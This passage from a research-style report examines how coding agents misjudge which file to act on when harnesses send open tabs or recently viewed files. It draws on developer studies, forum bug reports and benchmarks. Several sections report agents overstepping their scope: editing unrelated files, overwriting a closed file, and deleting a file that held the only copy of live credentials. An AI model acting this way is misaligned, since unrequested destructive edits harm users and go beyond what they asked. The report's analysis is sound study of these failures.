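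That is close to the 30% in the refund.py example, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the irrelevant code may have been in files that the developers needed to change, and some of the relevant code was in files they only needed to read. The developers had also never seen the program before, and people probably look at less irrelevant code in programs they know well.

The study also shows that the file a developer opens for a task may not be the one that needs changing. For a bug involving the color yellow, half of the developers first looked in a file called PencilPaint, apparently because of its name, but the fault was in PaintWindow. If one of them had then asked an agent to "fix the yellow bug", the active file would have reflected a mistaken guess. The agent should treat such a file as a hint about where to start reading, and be ready to make the change elsewhere.

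The developers left files open as reminders of code they expected to need again. Five of them put a hard task aside to do an easier one. They often closed these tabs to make room, and later needed about a minute to find their place again. Tabs left over from earlier tasks also made it harder to find the right one. Even a tab left open deliberately can therefore mislead an agent, because it may be a reminder for a different task.

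None of these studies measured which file was active when a developer sent a request to an agent. Developers may well return to the relevant file before they type, which would make the active tab more reliable at that moment than during work in general. They may also leave that file to read something else while they write the request. The ProCodeBench recordings could help settle this, since they include both the developers' requests to coding agents and the edits that followed. The researchers used the requests to choose examples but didn't compare the active file with the file that later changed.

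### When a recorded edit isn't an edit

A harness that relies on a history of actions also needs that history to be accurate. Soh checked the accuracy of Mylyn's records by having 15 people, mostly PhD students, do programming tasks while Mylyn recorded their activity and a second program recorded their screens. He and his colleagues then transcribed the videos and compared them with the records.

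The largest problem was with edits, the kind of activity that mattered most in ProCodeBench. Mylyn could record an edit whenever someone selected text in the editor, even if they changed nothing. Among recorded edits with a nonzero duration, Soh classed 92% as false because the video showed no change to the code at that point. Most false edits occurred when a participant was opening a file, moving to related code or searching for text. False edits lasted 24 seconds on average and true ones 144 seconds, so duration helped distinguish them, but not reliably.

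One of Mylyn's lead developers replied that recording "edits" when no text had changed was partly by design, because Mylyn's creators had assumed that time in the code editor was more productive than time spent looking through lists of files. Even when Soh counted text selections as real edits, about 75% of the recorded edits were still false.

Mylyn also missed about 6% of the time participants spent on their tasks, partly because it started recording only when they first interacted with a piece of code. It didn't record any scrolling and reading they did before that.

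If the version of Mylar in the field study also recorded text selections as edits, the study's edit ratio partly counted selections, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Soh's 62% doesn't depend on telling edits from selections, because he compared the files in the recordings with the files in the finished changes. But Mylyn also generates some events that the developer didn't directly cause, which could inflate the number of files they appeared to explore.

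A recorder that confuses selecting text with changing it could mislead a coding agent. If the user highlights a server address in staging_config.py to copy it, the recorder could log an edit, and the user would appear to be working on that file. ProCodeBench's extension avoids this error by logging the text that the developer inserted or deleted.

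## User reports of agents acting on the wrong file

Users have described on support forums and public issue trackers what happens when they have one file open and ask an agent about something else. Recordings of ordinary work don't show this. Most of the detailed reports concern Cursor. They show how editor state could lead an agent to the wrong file, but few include the prompt the model received, so the cause is often uncertain.

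### The active file instead of the conversation

The clearest report is *Agent receives unrelated “focused file / recently viewed” context without chat isolation*. A user had two unrelated investigations in separate folders of one repository. In one chat, the user worked only on the first, reading logs and writing an issue report. They then opened funcsea_deploy1.json, a file from the second investigation, and left it in the active tab. When they asked in the same chat what problems the customer had run into and which of them already had conclusions, the agent's answer included the second investigation, which the user had never mentioned.

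The user was running Cursor 3.12.30. Tech Dev Notes' release log, *Cursor IDE* (2026), lists 3.12.29 as the new stable version on July 21, so the incident probably happened in late July or August 2026.

The question could apply to either investigation, since both could involve problems and conclusions, so the agent has to weigh the conversation against the open tab. A colleague who had just spent an hour on the first investigation would hardly have considered the second. No file changed, but the user was writing up the case and could have included a detail from the wrong investigation. The user also couldn't see in the chat that the agent had received the other file's path, so the mix-up seemed to have no explanation.

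In this otherwise unusually complete account, the user selected Cursor's cloud agent as the affected product on the form, although everything they describe happens in the desktop editor.

A 2024 complaint looks similar but probably had a different cause. In *Cursor No Longer Keeps the Old Files in Current Messsage Context*, users reported that Cursor answered follow-up messages using only the active file and ignored files they had tagged earlier in the chat. If the harness had stopped sending the tagged files, the model could not have used them. In the 2026 case, the model apparently had the earlier conversation and still acted on the wrong file.

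### Browsing taken as an assignment

In September 2025, a user in *Is there a way to disable adding `Active Tab` to every chat?* described reading plans for future work while the agent was busy. When the agent reached a stopping point, the user gave it new instructions, but it started on the future work instead. The user believed this happened because that plan was in the last tab they had opened. The agent didn't really succeed, since the rest of its context was about the old task.

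The timing may have contributed, because an agent that has just finished a piece of work has less reason to expect the next message to continue it and more reason to rely on the open tab. The user didn't quote the instructions. Taking them to refer to the plan for future work was reasonable if they said something like "go on to the next part", but much less so if they described a specific change.

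Another user in the same thread wrote that for people who leave the coding to the agent, the open file is rarely the one they want it to work on. In *How to globally disable the inclusion of Tabs by default*, a user estimated that 80% of the documents they reviewed were irrelevant to the task. This offhand figure isn't far from Soh's 62% for files that developers touched but didn't change.

### Closed files treated as current

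A_K2 starts new chats to get an independent check on earlier work. When the new chats kept repeating the old chats' mistakes, A_K2 traced the repetition to a file on Cursor's list of recently viewed files. The thread describes four more incidents, apparently all A_K2's own.

In one report, A_K2 asked a new chat to edit a plan that was open in the editor, but the agent edited an unrelated README file that A_K2 had closed. The agent explained that README.md was the only recently viewed file listed and that no files were listed as open. If that was accurate, the harness had failed to report the open plan, and more complete editor state might have prevented the mistake. The agent asked which file contained the plan after making the edit, but it would have been more useful to ask before.

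In another report, A_K2 had only one document open, a plan they call xyz-plan.md, and asked the agent to "implement this plan". The agent began searching elsewhere. When A_K2 stopped it, the agent said it had seen the open plan but had taken the request to mean qrs-plan.md, a closed file from the previous chat. The agent gave the open file too little weight, since "this plan" refers to the document on screen and Cursor's staff describe focused and open files as the strongest ambient signal. A harness that sent only the active file, as Claude Code's extension does, might have avoided the error.

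In a third incident, A_K2 asked GPT-5.5 to vet version 2 of a document, and the agent also read and used version 1, which was closed, to help with the review. A_K2 wanted a judgment of version 2 alone, though many reviewers would want to compare the two versions.

The overwritten file was potentially the most damaging case. The user wanted a new file, but a Gemini model replaced a closed one. Its stated reason was an inference from the old file's name.

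Another user in the thread had worked through about 65 items in a CSV file from Semrush, a tool that audits websites for search engines. After a second audit, the user opened a new chat and pasted screenshots of the six remaining items. The agent also read the old CSV and began making changes based on it. The old file was misleading because it closely resembled what the user was asking about, as did the "hard negatives" that Lee and colleagues put into prompts.

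### Asking the agent for its reasons

A_K2 linked four incidents to the list of recently viewed files based on what the agent said afterward. Such an answer can be good evidence of what was in the prompt, because the list is still there when the user asks and the model can copy file names from it. Cursor's staff have also confirmed that the harness sends such a list.

The agent's explanation is weaker evidence of why it acted. When a user asks for a reason, the model writes new text that fits the conversation so far, and it may have no record of what determined its earlier choice. The question can also suggest the answer. A_K2 asked why the agent was touching the README "instead of the plan that's open in the editor", which pointed the model to the editor. The agent might have mentioned the list of open tabs even if it had picked the README for another reason.

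The agent could have found these files in other ways. Agents routinely search the workspace, and a search for a plan would find qrs-plan.md whether or not the user had recently viewed it. In that case, A_K2 saw the agent searching before it gave its explanation. An agent about to create a file may also find an existing one with a suitable name.

Running the same request several times with the list and several times without it would help separate these explanations. A_K2 couldn't easily do this, because Cursor had no setting that removed the list.

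### Faults in the harness

Some edits to the wrong file can be explained without reference to the model. In *The wrong file is edited if the active file is different*, issue 5768 for the open-source coding assistant Continue, maximelebastard reported that an edit meant for A.txt was applied to B.txt after the user switched tabs. The issue gives five steps to reproduce this in version 1.1.32, reports it in both VS Code and PHPStorm, and lists the model as "any". The user had specified the file, so the model did not have to infer which one to edit. The fault resembles the one in *Cursor Applies Changes to Incorrect File When Not Opened*, where the button for applying a change targeted the open tab.

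Open tabs can also make an edit fail without sending it to the wrong file. In Roo Code, another open-source agent for VS Code, changes to several files at once failed whenever the user had a Git comparison open. In *fix(environment): Filter out non-text tab inputs*, hassoncs (2025) traced the failure to how the harness handled those tabs, which is much firmer evidence of a cause than a model's explanation of its own behavior. The project adopted the fix on July 29, 2025.

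*IDE Context Leak* reports that the agent in Google's Antigravity can receive project A as its workspace and a file from project B as the active document. This happens when the user works with the agent in project A, opens project B in a second window, opens a file there and sends a message from B. The user who reported this warns that changes meant for one project could end up in the other, but doesn't describe this happening.

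In those steps, the user has moved to project B, so the active document is correct and the workspace is out of date. An agent that always treated the active file as unreliable would choose the wrong project. If the account is accurate, Antigravity's own agent receives the active file, which Google doesn't appear to document.

A second Antigravity thread, *Bug Report*, describes the agent reading and changing files in unrelated projects. It includes no version number or steps to reproduce the problem, and the cause could be open documents, earlier conversation or something else.

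Several other cases are just as hard to classify:

- In *Just Started Using Cursor*, a user with index.html open asked for changes to index.php, and the agent tried to apply them to index.html. Either the model or the software that applied its edits could have been at fault.
- In *Agent gets confused about context file locations, for explicitly referenced files*, a user of Cursor 2.0.34 attached the exact file they wanted changed. The agent still occasionally chose a file with the same name in another folder.
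- Dietrich attached two small files to a JetBrains chat that used Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant added unrelated files from a different project and seemed to read outdated versions of the attached ones. Dietrich hadn't seen this with GPT-5.4 mini, but support said that users had reported similar behavior with other models.

Agents can edit the wrong file even when the user has no tabs open. In 2024, users of OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, discussed this problem in *[Bug]: CodeAct repeatedly edits the wrong file*. The agent's edit command didn't take a file name, and the model often failed to open the right file first. One proposal was to make the model supply the file name with every edit.

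### When the agent ignores the open file

Other Cursor users have had the opposite problem. After Cursor stopped attaching the whole current file in 2025, the chat box showed a label such as "2 Tabs" instead of a file name. In *How to disable cursor from showing X Tab instead of file name*, a user complained that the agent searched and edited the whole project without connecting their requests to those tabs.

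In *Agents suddenly can't see currently open tabs*, a user of Cursor 1.4.3 also saw the label while the agent searched for things on the screen. The searching stopped when the user dragged the file into the chat. This user rated Cursor "unusable", but the user whose agent answered about the wrong investigation said Cursor still worked.

A "2 Tabs" label in the chat box could be worse than no label. A user who sees it has good reason to think the agent will use both tabs, and so to write "change the heading" without naming either file. If the agent doesn't use the tabs, the label has led the user to leave out the file name, which the agent needed.

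In late November 2025, *Cursor is having trouble finding open files* (2025) described wasted searches and edits to the wrong files. The user opened a single web page from the Downloads folder and asked the agent to make the page's countdown timer end on Monday at midnight. The agent searched other files and often failed to find the page. When the user opened a file on a remote server, the agent edited other files there, apparently at random.

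The problem had begun within the previous two weeks and occurred only when the user opened a single file instead of a folder. Cursor's staff called it a bug in single-file mode. The case shows the harm an agent can do when it doesn't recognize the open file, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary project.

Users also disagree about whether Cursor should attach the open file automatically. In *Cursor 0.46 Context*, one user asked for this behavior to be brought back. Another replied that Cursor still did it for them, which bothered them because they and the agent were working on different things. The first user added that the agent sometimes still changed the old file from earlier in the chat, so wrong edits can happen even when Cursor doesn't attach the open file.

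Version 2.0 removed the commands for adding open tabs to a chat. In *2.0 Why remove /add-active-tabs*, some users said that the agent now missed things it needed. Another replied that the agent already had information about the active tab, the cursor's line and the open files. Both may be right, since an agent can have a file's path without reading the file. One user who missed the commands mainly wanted to add several related files at once.

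In *Restrict editing to files open in the IDE*, from October 2025, a user of Cursor 1.7.46 described a standing rule that the agent must never edit a file that wasn't open. The agent still changed package.json and tsconfig.json, two closed configuration files. The user's tests suggested that the agent knew only about the focused tab and some recent files, and it couldn't follow the rule without a full list of open files. For most people an open tab is at best a hint about the target, but this user meant the tabs to limit which files the agent could edit.

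### Cursor's case for sending the list

Cursor's staff told the user who had done two investigations that the behavior was expected and not a bug. They called sending the list a trade-off, because the agent may give too much weight to the focused file with the list and may edit unrelated code without it. They gave no figures for either error.

The complaints about ignored tabs fit this argument, though two of the reports may reflect bugs, and none compares the same request with and without the list. The argument is stronger for telling the agent which file the user is looking at than for including closed files, although these could help when someone closes a file and then asks for another change to it.

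Cursor could test the claim by randomly assigning chats to three groups. The agent would receive no editor state in the first, only the focused file in the second, and the full list in the third. GitHub used such randomized tests to tune its neighboring-tabs feature. Cursor would need to record which files the agent read and edited, whether the user had named a file, and whether the user undid the edit or redirected the agent.

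The analysis should separate unwanted edits to files on the list of open files from unwanted edits to all other files. Sending the list should increase the first kind if the model gives it too much weight, and reduce the second kind if staff are right about its benefit. For the group that isn't sent the list, the harness would still have to save the list it would have sent, so that researchers could sort the edits the same way.

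Such a test would need many chats. If the agent edits the wrong file in 1% of chats without the list and 0.8% with it, Cursor would need about 35,000 chats in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A vendor with many users could collect that many, but a forum user couldn't. Comparing error rates before and after a new release would be easier but less reliable, because the model and other parts of the prompt may change at the same time.

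Users whose agent doesn't receive the list of open tabs may learn to name files more often, which would reduce wrong edits but take more effort. The test should therefore run long enough to show this change, and count how often users attach or name files.

### Claude Code, Copilot and Codex

Similar accounts for other popular agents are scarce. At least one Claude Code user patched the VS Code extension to stop it from attaching the open file, but that doesn't show the agent ever edited the wrong file. As of December 2026, there appears to be no detailed public report of an open tab causing OpenAI's Codex to make a wrong edit. Codex's transcripts don't show the editor state, which may make such errors hard to trace.

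The Copilot complaints are old and mostly about missing context. In *How do you send context with inline chat (vscode)?*, a user noticed that Copilot had stopped sending open files. A personal blog post, *github copilot chat what why dont you know about my selected file*, reported that Copilot Chat no longer included selected code automatically after its beta release. Both describe chat features rather than agents.

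Copilot's defaults may partly explain why its users complain less about unwanted files. According to VS Code, its Local harness by default includes the active editor in "Ask" mode but only suggests the file as an attachment in "Agent" mode. A user who has to accept the suggestion is less likely to send a file by accident. But people may be reporting such problems in places that are harder to search, so the small number of posts doesn't show that these agents make fewer mistakes.

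### How much the posts can establish

The table compares the main cases. It gives the date, version and model where the user supplied them or other details reveal them.

| What happened | Date | Product and version | Model | Steps to reproduce | Basis for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered about the focused investigation | Late July 2026 or later | Cursor 3.12.30 | Unknown | Yes | User's inference, accepted by staff |
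| Started on future plans | September 2025 | Cursor, version unknown | Unknown | No | User's inference |
| Edited a closed README | April 2026 or later | Cursor, probably 3.0.16 or later | Probably GPT-5.4 or Codex 5.3 | No | Agent's account |
| Followed an old plan | 2026 | Cursor, version unknown | Unknown | No | Agent's account, paraphrased |
| Used version 1 to review version 2 | 2026 | Cursor 3.1.x | GPT-5.5 | No | Agent's account |
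| Overwrote a closed file | 2026 | Cursor, version unknown | Gemini, version unknown | No | Agent's account |
| Acted on an old CSV | 2026 | Cursor, version unknown | Auto or Claude Sonnet | No | User's inference |
| Put A.txt's edit in B.txt | 2025 | Continue 1.1.32 | "Any" | Yes | Effect of switching tabs |
| Received mismatched projects | Unknown | Antigravity, version unknown | Unknown | Yes | User's description |
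| Searched for the open tab | 2025 | Cursor 1.4.3 | "Any" | Yes | Dragging the file in fixed it |
| Couldn't find the open web page | November 2025 | Cursor 2.1.39 | Auto | Yes | Staff's diagnosis |

None of the closed-file cases includes steps that someone else could follow. Even when a user gives steps, repeating them once may not reveal a misjudgment by the model, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. By contrast, a faulty button should misbehave every time the conditions are right. In *Please stop automatically adding “Tab*, Cursor's staff said they couldn't reproduce some of the problems users reported.

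The posts also can't show how common these errors are, because a user whose agent correctly guesses the file from an open tab has no reason to write about it. Some complaints appear more than once. On October 1, 2025, staff answered a complaint in the feature request *Please stop automatically adding “Tab* by asking for a bug report. A user then posted *Add ability to remove 'Active Tab(s)' to context by default* as a bug, while agreeing that it was really a feature request. A later request for an off switch cites three of the incidents in A_K2's thread, so counting posts would count those incidents twice.

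Logs could settle many of these questions, but users often can't or won't supply them. Staff asked A_K2 for the model and a request ID to help find the exchange, but A_K2 had deleted the chats and could only guess which of four models had edited the README. The user with the countdown timer had a screen recording but didn't want to post it publicly because it contained personal information. On its form, Cursor asks for a request ID "with privacy disabled", which may exclude people working on confidential code.

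A more complete report can change the diagnosis. In *Updated a different file than the one in the editor*, a Cursor 2.0 user supplied a screenshot, the model's name and a request ID. Staff concluded that the agent had changed the right file. Cursor had opened the file in a second tab under its full path and displayed the changes there, so it looked like a different file.

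## How often agents mistake the target or the scope

Researchers have counted errors like those in the forum posts across thousands of recorded sessions and benchmark runs. Most of these studies record what the agent did but not what was on the user's screen, so even a high count doesn't show that open tabs caused the errors.

### Objections in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with an agent as text files, which some developers publish along with their code. The rest came from developers who agreed to share their command-line sessions through a tool called Entire.io.

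GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass checked whether the quoted evidence supported each episode and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes and overreached in 10.20%. About 39% of the overreach episodes also involved misread intent, so about a third of all episodes had at least one of the two problems.

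These percentages are shares of the episodes in which something had already gone wrong, not of all sessions. The 26.95% amounts to about 4,340 misreadings. If each occurred in a different session, 21% of sessions would contain one, and the share would be lower if some sessions contained several. The same calculation gives at most 8% for overreach. But the count leaves out errors that developers fixed without comment, and a user who finds logging code in staging_config.py may just press undo.

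Underspecified requests contributed to 44.10% of the misreadings, or about 1,900 episodes. The refund.py case would probably be among them, but none of the study's seven cause labels covers editor state.

The cause labels are also among the least reliable in the study. In a sample of 100 episodes, the two experts initially agreed with each other in only 65%, and GPT-5.4 matched the labels they later agreed on in 72%.

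Many cases of overreach probably have little to do with open files. In one session, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slide's proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Tang and colleagues found that agents often treated a question as permission to change code or added unrequested infrastructure to a small task, either of which could happen with no tabs open.

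The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, as did the share of episodes that involved overreach. Current models may therefore do better than these averages.

### IDE sessions and command-line sessions

Agents in an IDE usually receive editor state, while agents in a terminal often don't. If editor state misleads agents, errors of target and scope should be more common in IDE sessions. The table compares the two groups, using rates per 100 sessions estimated from the published shares and session counts.

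| Measure | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent, share of episodes | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Overreach, share of episodes | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Underspecified request as a cause, share of episodes | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Misread intent, episodes per 100 sessions | about 24 | about 17 |
| Overreach, episodes per 100 sessions | about 10 | about 5 |
| Episodes of any kind per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |

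Every row is consistent with editor state causing errors. Each group has thousands of episodes, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but other differences between the groups could explain it.

About 80% of the command-line sessions used Claude Code, while the IDE sessions used Cursor, GitHub Copilot or an agent that the log didn't identify. People tend to give command-line agents larger jobs and to work back and forth with agents in an IDE, so they have more chances to object to details in an IDE. The command-line sessions also date mostly from later in the period, when agents were making fewer errors overall. Tang and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to working in an IDE.

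They repeated the comparison using only SpecStory logs, and the main differences were in the same direction. Those differences are therefore less likely to have come from combining two collections, but the agents, tasks and dates still differed.

The groups also don't divide neatly into agents with editor state and agents without it, since some command-line agents connect to an IDE.

Another possible explanation is that people leave out file names in IDEs because they expect the agent to see their screen, which would fit the higher share of underspecified requests there. If so, the IDE contributes to misreadings by changing what users write. The agent could then give the open file too much weight or ignore it. Some Cursor users reported that it ignored open files when the chat box displayed "2 Tabs". These two errors need opposite fixes, but the comparison doesn't separate them.

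The logs might help if they showed the developer's open tabs, cursor position or selections, but Tang and colleagues mention only the developer's messages, the agent's replies and traces of tool calls, such as file edits and commands. Some exported messages may contain text that the harness added, but the researchers didn't instruct GPT-5.4 to look for it when finding episodes and labeling their causes. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause in 26.85% of the episodes, and the researchers suggest recording more, such as snapshots of the project.

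Even without editor state, the existing logs could help set a rough upper limit on the share of misreadings that open tabs could explain. Researchers could sample misreadings from IDE sessions and count how often the developer's correction pointed to a different file. If that happened in 15 of 300 misreadings, the share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. Open tabs could explain only some of those cases.

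### Unrequested changes at Meta

*Wink* comes from Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent through a VS Code extension. The researchers sampled about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of use. Each trajectory records a run, including the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and actions, and their results. A language model flagged unrequested changes in 2,833 of them, or 6.62%.

Unlike the shares of episodes, this percentage includes runs in which nobody complained, so it comes closer to measuring how often agents exceed their scope. It is similar to the 8% ceiling for overreach in the public logs, although the definitions differ.

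The category combines unrequested changes with edits to files unrelated to the request. It would include both adding an extra function to refund.py and putting logging in staging_config.py. Some scope errors may also fall under "did not follow instructions", a larger category (15.95%) that includes excessive editing.

The researchers wanted at least 80% of the model's flags to be correct, so up to a fifth may be false alarms. The model may also have missed other cases. The rate was 6.55% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the agent and 5.2% when Claude Opus 4.5 did, a statistically significant difference.

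All these developers used the same extension, so the study avoids one difference that complicates comparisons between IDE and command-line sessions. But it has no group whose agent worked without editor state. The published categories don't show how often the agent's unrequested edits went to the file that was active when the request arrived, though Meta could check this if it keeps records of the active file for each request.

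### Wrong files without open tabs

Despite its name, *IDE-Bench* doesn't test how agents use editor state. Its agents can search, read, edit and run code with tools like those in an IDE, but their system prompt includes no information about open tabs, cursor position or selection. Fifteen models each attempted 80 tasks five times, for a total of 6,000 runs.

The benchmark labels a run "wrong file targeting" if more than half of the agent's edits fail, for example because the tools reject them for syntax errors, and the agent has explored less than 30% of the available files. The rule doesn't check whether the agent edited the file that needed changing. It could therefore miss a run in which the agent successfully edited the wrong file, or apply the label when the agent made malformed edits to the right one.

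Wrong file targeting was not among the three most common failures, each of which appeared in at least 27.6% of failed runs. The most common was "premature editing", in which the agent read fewer than three files before its first edit. This happened in 63.0% of failed runs, though each of the five strongest models did it in only 8 to 30 of its 400 runs. An open tab might be especially likely to mislead agents that edit prematurely, because they read little that could correct a bad first guess.

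*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured edits to the wrong file more directly, by comparing the repository before and after each run. The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks based on 115 repositories. In its file-management tasks, the agent must delete a given file, find and delete a file that doesn't belong in a folder, or move a function to another file. The prompt gives the path of the relevant file or folder.

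The table shows how often agents changed unrelated files or deleted files without being asked. It also shows how often they failed the task, according to a language model that agreed with human reviewers on this question 72% of the time.

| Harness | Model | Changed unrelated files | Made unrequested deletions | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 1.0% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
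| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 8.0% | 40.5% |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 2.0% | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.5% | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.0% | 72.0% |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
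| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

The highest rate of changes to unrelated files, 21.5%, comes from one combination of harness and model, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 runs per row. If so, that combination changed unrelated files in 43 runs and Claude Code did in 16.

A low rate of changes to unrelated files can also mean that the agent achieved little. Agno with Qwen3-Coder-30B never changed an unrelated file, but it failed 90% of the tasks. The harness also made a large difference. The same model changed unrelated files far more often in OpenHands than in smolagents. Do and colleagues link the changes in OpenHands to its file tool, which can write even when a task requires only reading. In separate tasks that asked the agent only to run or test a function, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash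 changed existing files in 30% of runs.

When agents had to find the file that didn't belong in a folder, some deleted the wrong one because they hadn't checked what each file imported.

Agents therefore change and delete the wrong files even when the prompt gives a path and mentions no open tabs.

### When the prompt doesn't state the limits

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a user makes a harmless request without stating its limits. In one scenario, the user asks for a cleanup of a folder with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one, .env.old, holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. A careful agent would have removed the junk and asked about the rest.

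To see how much an explicit limit helps, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except that only one included a section on the scope of the user's consent. The table shows how often Claude Code exceeded the permitted scope with each of three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Permitted scope stated | Statement removed | Additional scenarios with overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
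| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 13 of 76 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 13 of 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 9 of 76 |

Removing the statement increased overreach with all three models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The largest relative change, from 0.0% to 17.1%, was with GLM-4.6, a non-Anthropic model running in Anthropic's harness. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. In another run of the original scenarios, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 6.6% of those without the statement, instead of 21.1%.

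The experiment suggests that agents follow stated limits more reliably than limits they have to infer. A user who types "now add logging" in an IDE states no limits, so the agent has to infer them from the conversation, the code and whatever the harness adds. A list of open files gives the agent more places to consider but doesn't mark which ones are off limits. Qu and colleagues didn't include editor state in their scenarios, so their results don't show whether such a list would make overreach more or less common. A single open file might even encourage the agent to keep its changes small.

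In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which in this study stopped to ask before continuing. The researchers tested the agents with permission checks turned off, so users who approve each action should see fewer completed violations. The study used an automatic rule to flag overreach, and human reviewers agreed with 76% of its flags in a sample of 50 runs.

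OpenHands had the lowest rates of overreach here, but in the benchmark by Do and colleagues it had some of the highest rates of changes to unrelated files. So a harness's ranking depends heavily on its settings and on which errors the researchers count.

### What Cursor users praise and blame

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026), in *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, classified 14,714 posts written on Cursor's forum between August 2023 and November 2025. They labeled 1,000 posts by hand to develop a set of topics, then used GPT-5 mini to label the rest. GPT-5 mini also labeled each post as positive, neutral or negative, and a manual check of 1,000 of these sentiment labels found 81% agreement.

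"Context & Indexing" had the most positive posts of any topic (406) and the most negative posts (667), partly because it was the largest topic, with about 13% of all posts. About 34% of its posts were negative, compared with 45% of posts overall and 81% of posts about agents' reliability, so users complained about context less than the number of negative posts suggests.

Besides editor state, the topic also covers how Cursor indexes and searches a project, how much text the model can take in, and users' rules, documentation and chat history. A complaint about an unwanted "Active Tab" label might belong under this topic or under the user interface, and a report of an edit to the wrong file might belong under agent reliability. The 667 negative posts are therefore not a count of complaints about open tabs.

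The positive posts are hard to interpret too, because 61% of them were feature requests. Xue and colleagues found that users often expressed appreciation while proposing an improvement. A positive post could therefore still describe a problem, for example if the user liked automatic context but wanted a way to turn it off.

The posts cover Cursor's 2025 switch to the "Active Tab" label but end before April 2026, when A_K2 reported the list of recently viewed files. Xue and colleagues recommend that AI-based IDEs show users what the model received and why the IDE chose it, because users otherwise have to guess what went wrong.

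## Remedies and the evidence for them

Harness developers can change what the model receives, model developers can train it to use that information better, and users can say more explicitly what they want. No published experiment appears to measure whether any of these steps reduces edits to the wrong file, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

### Warnings and labels

The simplest remedy is to state in the prompt that the listed files may be irrelevant. Cursor's harness already includes this warning, but Cursor's staff say that the model can still give the focused file too much weight. The warning applies equally to every file on the list, so it doesn't help the model choose among them. A model that follows it might also rely less on the list when the user types "fix this" and means the open file.

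Instead of a general warning, the harness could send facts, such as that the user opened staging_config.py 20 seconds ago and hasn't edited it, and that refund.py has changed six times during this chat. In the ProCodeBench recordings, edits were a far better guide to intent than views, so these details should help. The harness would have to record edits accurately, which Mylyn failed to do.

Another option is to show users what the harness is about to send, as Xue and colleagues recommend. Claude Code's VS Code extension displays the open file's name in the prompt box. According to Anthropic (2026), users have been able to remove the file by clicking an X beside its name since September 11, 2026. A similar X removes the selected text, and its label comes back when the user selects something else.

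If the user in the refund.py case sees "staging_config.py" in the box, they can remove it or name the right file. They can also see from the label what context the agent has, which helps them judge whether "this" will be clear. But the label helps only if they look at it before pressing Enter.

### Switches

Cursor users have asked for a way to turn off automatic context since 2025. In *Is there a way to disable adding `Active Tab` to every chat?*, one wanted users to decide what Cursor adds. In *Please stop automatically adding “Tab*, another asked for a settings toggle because even a bare reference to an unrelated tab had confused the agent.

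As of late November 2026, people in A_K2's thread were still asking for a switch to turn editor context off. Cursor's staff had written there that more reports would make the switch easier to prioritize, but they hadn't announced one. By then, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex's command-line tool and Codex in JetBrains AI Assistant all had some way to turn editor context off.

Anthropic added a switch to Claude Code for the open file on September 14, 2026, and one for selected text on October 14. Anthropic says both also apply when Claude Code runs in VS Code's built-in terminal. A user who turns off automatic selections can still highlight lines and press a keyboard shortcut to add a reference to them. This suits people who often leave text highlighted, because a highlight then reaches the agent only when they send it.

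One user in A_K2's thread proposed two switches for Cursor, one for recently viewed files and one for open and focused files. The switch for recently viewed files would be on by default, so nothing would change for people who rely on that list. Separate switches make sense because the two kinds of information cause different errors. The table compares the switches with two other changes to the harness.

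| Change to the harness | The active tab belongs to other work | A closed file is left over from an earlier chat | The user means the open file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending recently viewed files | No effect | Removes the path | No effect |
| Stop sending open and focused files | Removes the path, unless it is also in the viewing history | No effect | The agent has to search or ask |
| List only files viewed during this chat | Helps only if the user opened the file before the chat | Removes the path | No effect if the active file stays on the list |
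| Send editor state only when the agent requests it | Removes the path unless the agent requests it | Removes the path unless the agent requests it | Works if the agent requests it |

Turning off the viewing history would therefore address most of A_K2's complaints, with little downside for anyone who types "fix this". It wouldn't help the user whose agent confused two investigations, because the misleading file was in the active tab. Turning off the focused file would help that user, but it would also remove the information that Cursor's staff say keeps the agent from changing unrelated code.

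No setting can stop an agent from finding a file by searching. The user with the Semrush audit might have had the same problem without the list, since a search for audit results could also have found the old CSV.

### State for one chat, or on request

In *Agent receives unrelated “focused file / recently viewed” context without chat isolation*, Cursor's staff explain that this context is specific to a window. Two unrelated chats in the same window can therefore receive the same viewing history.

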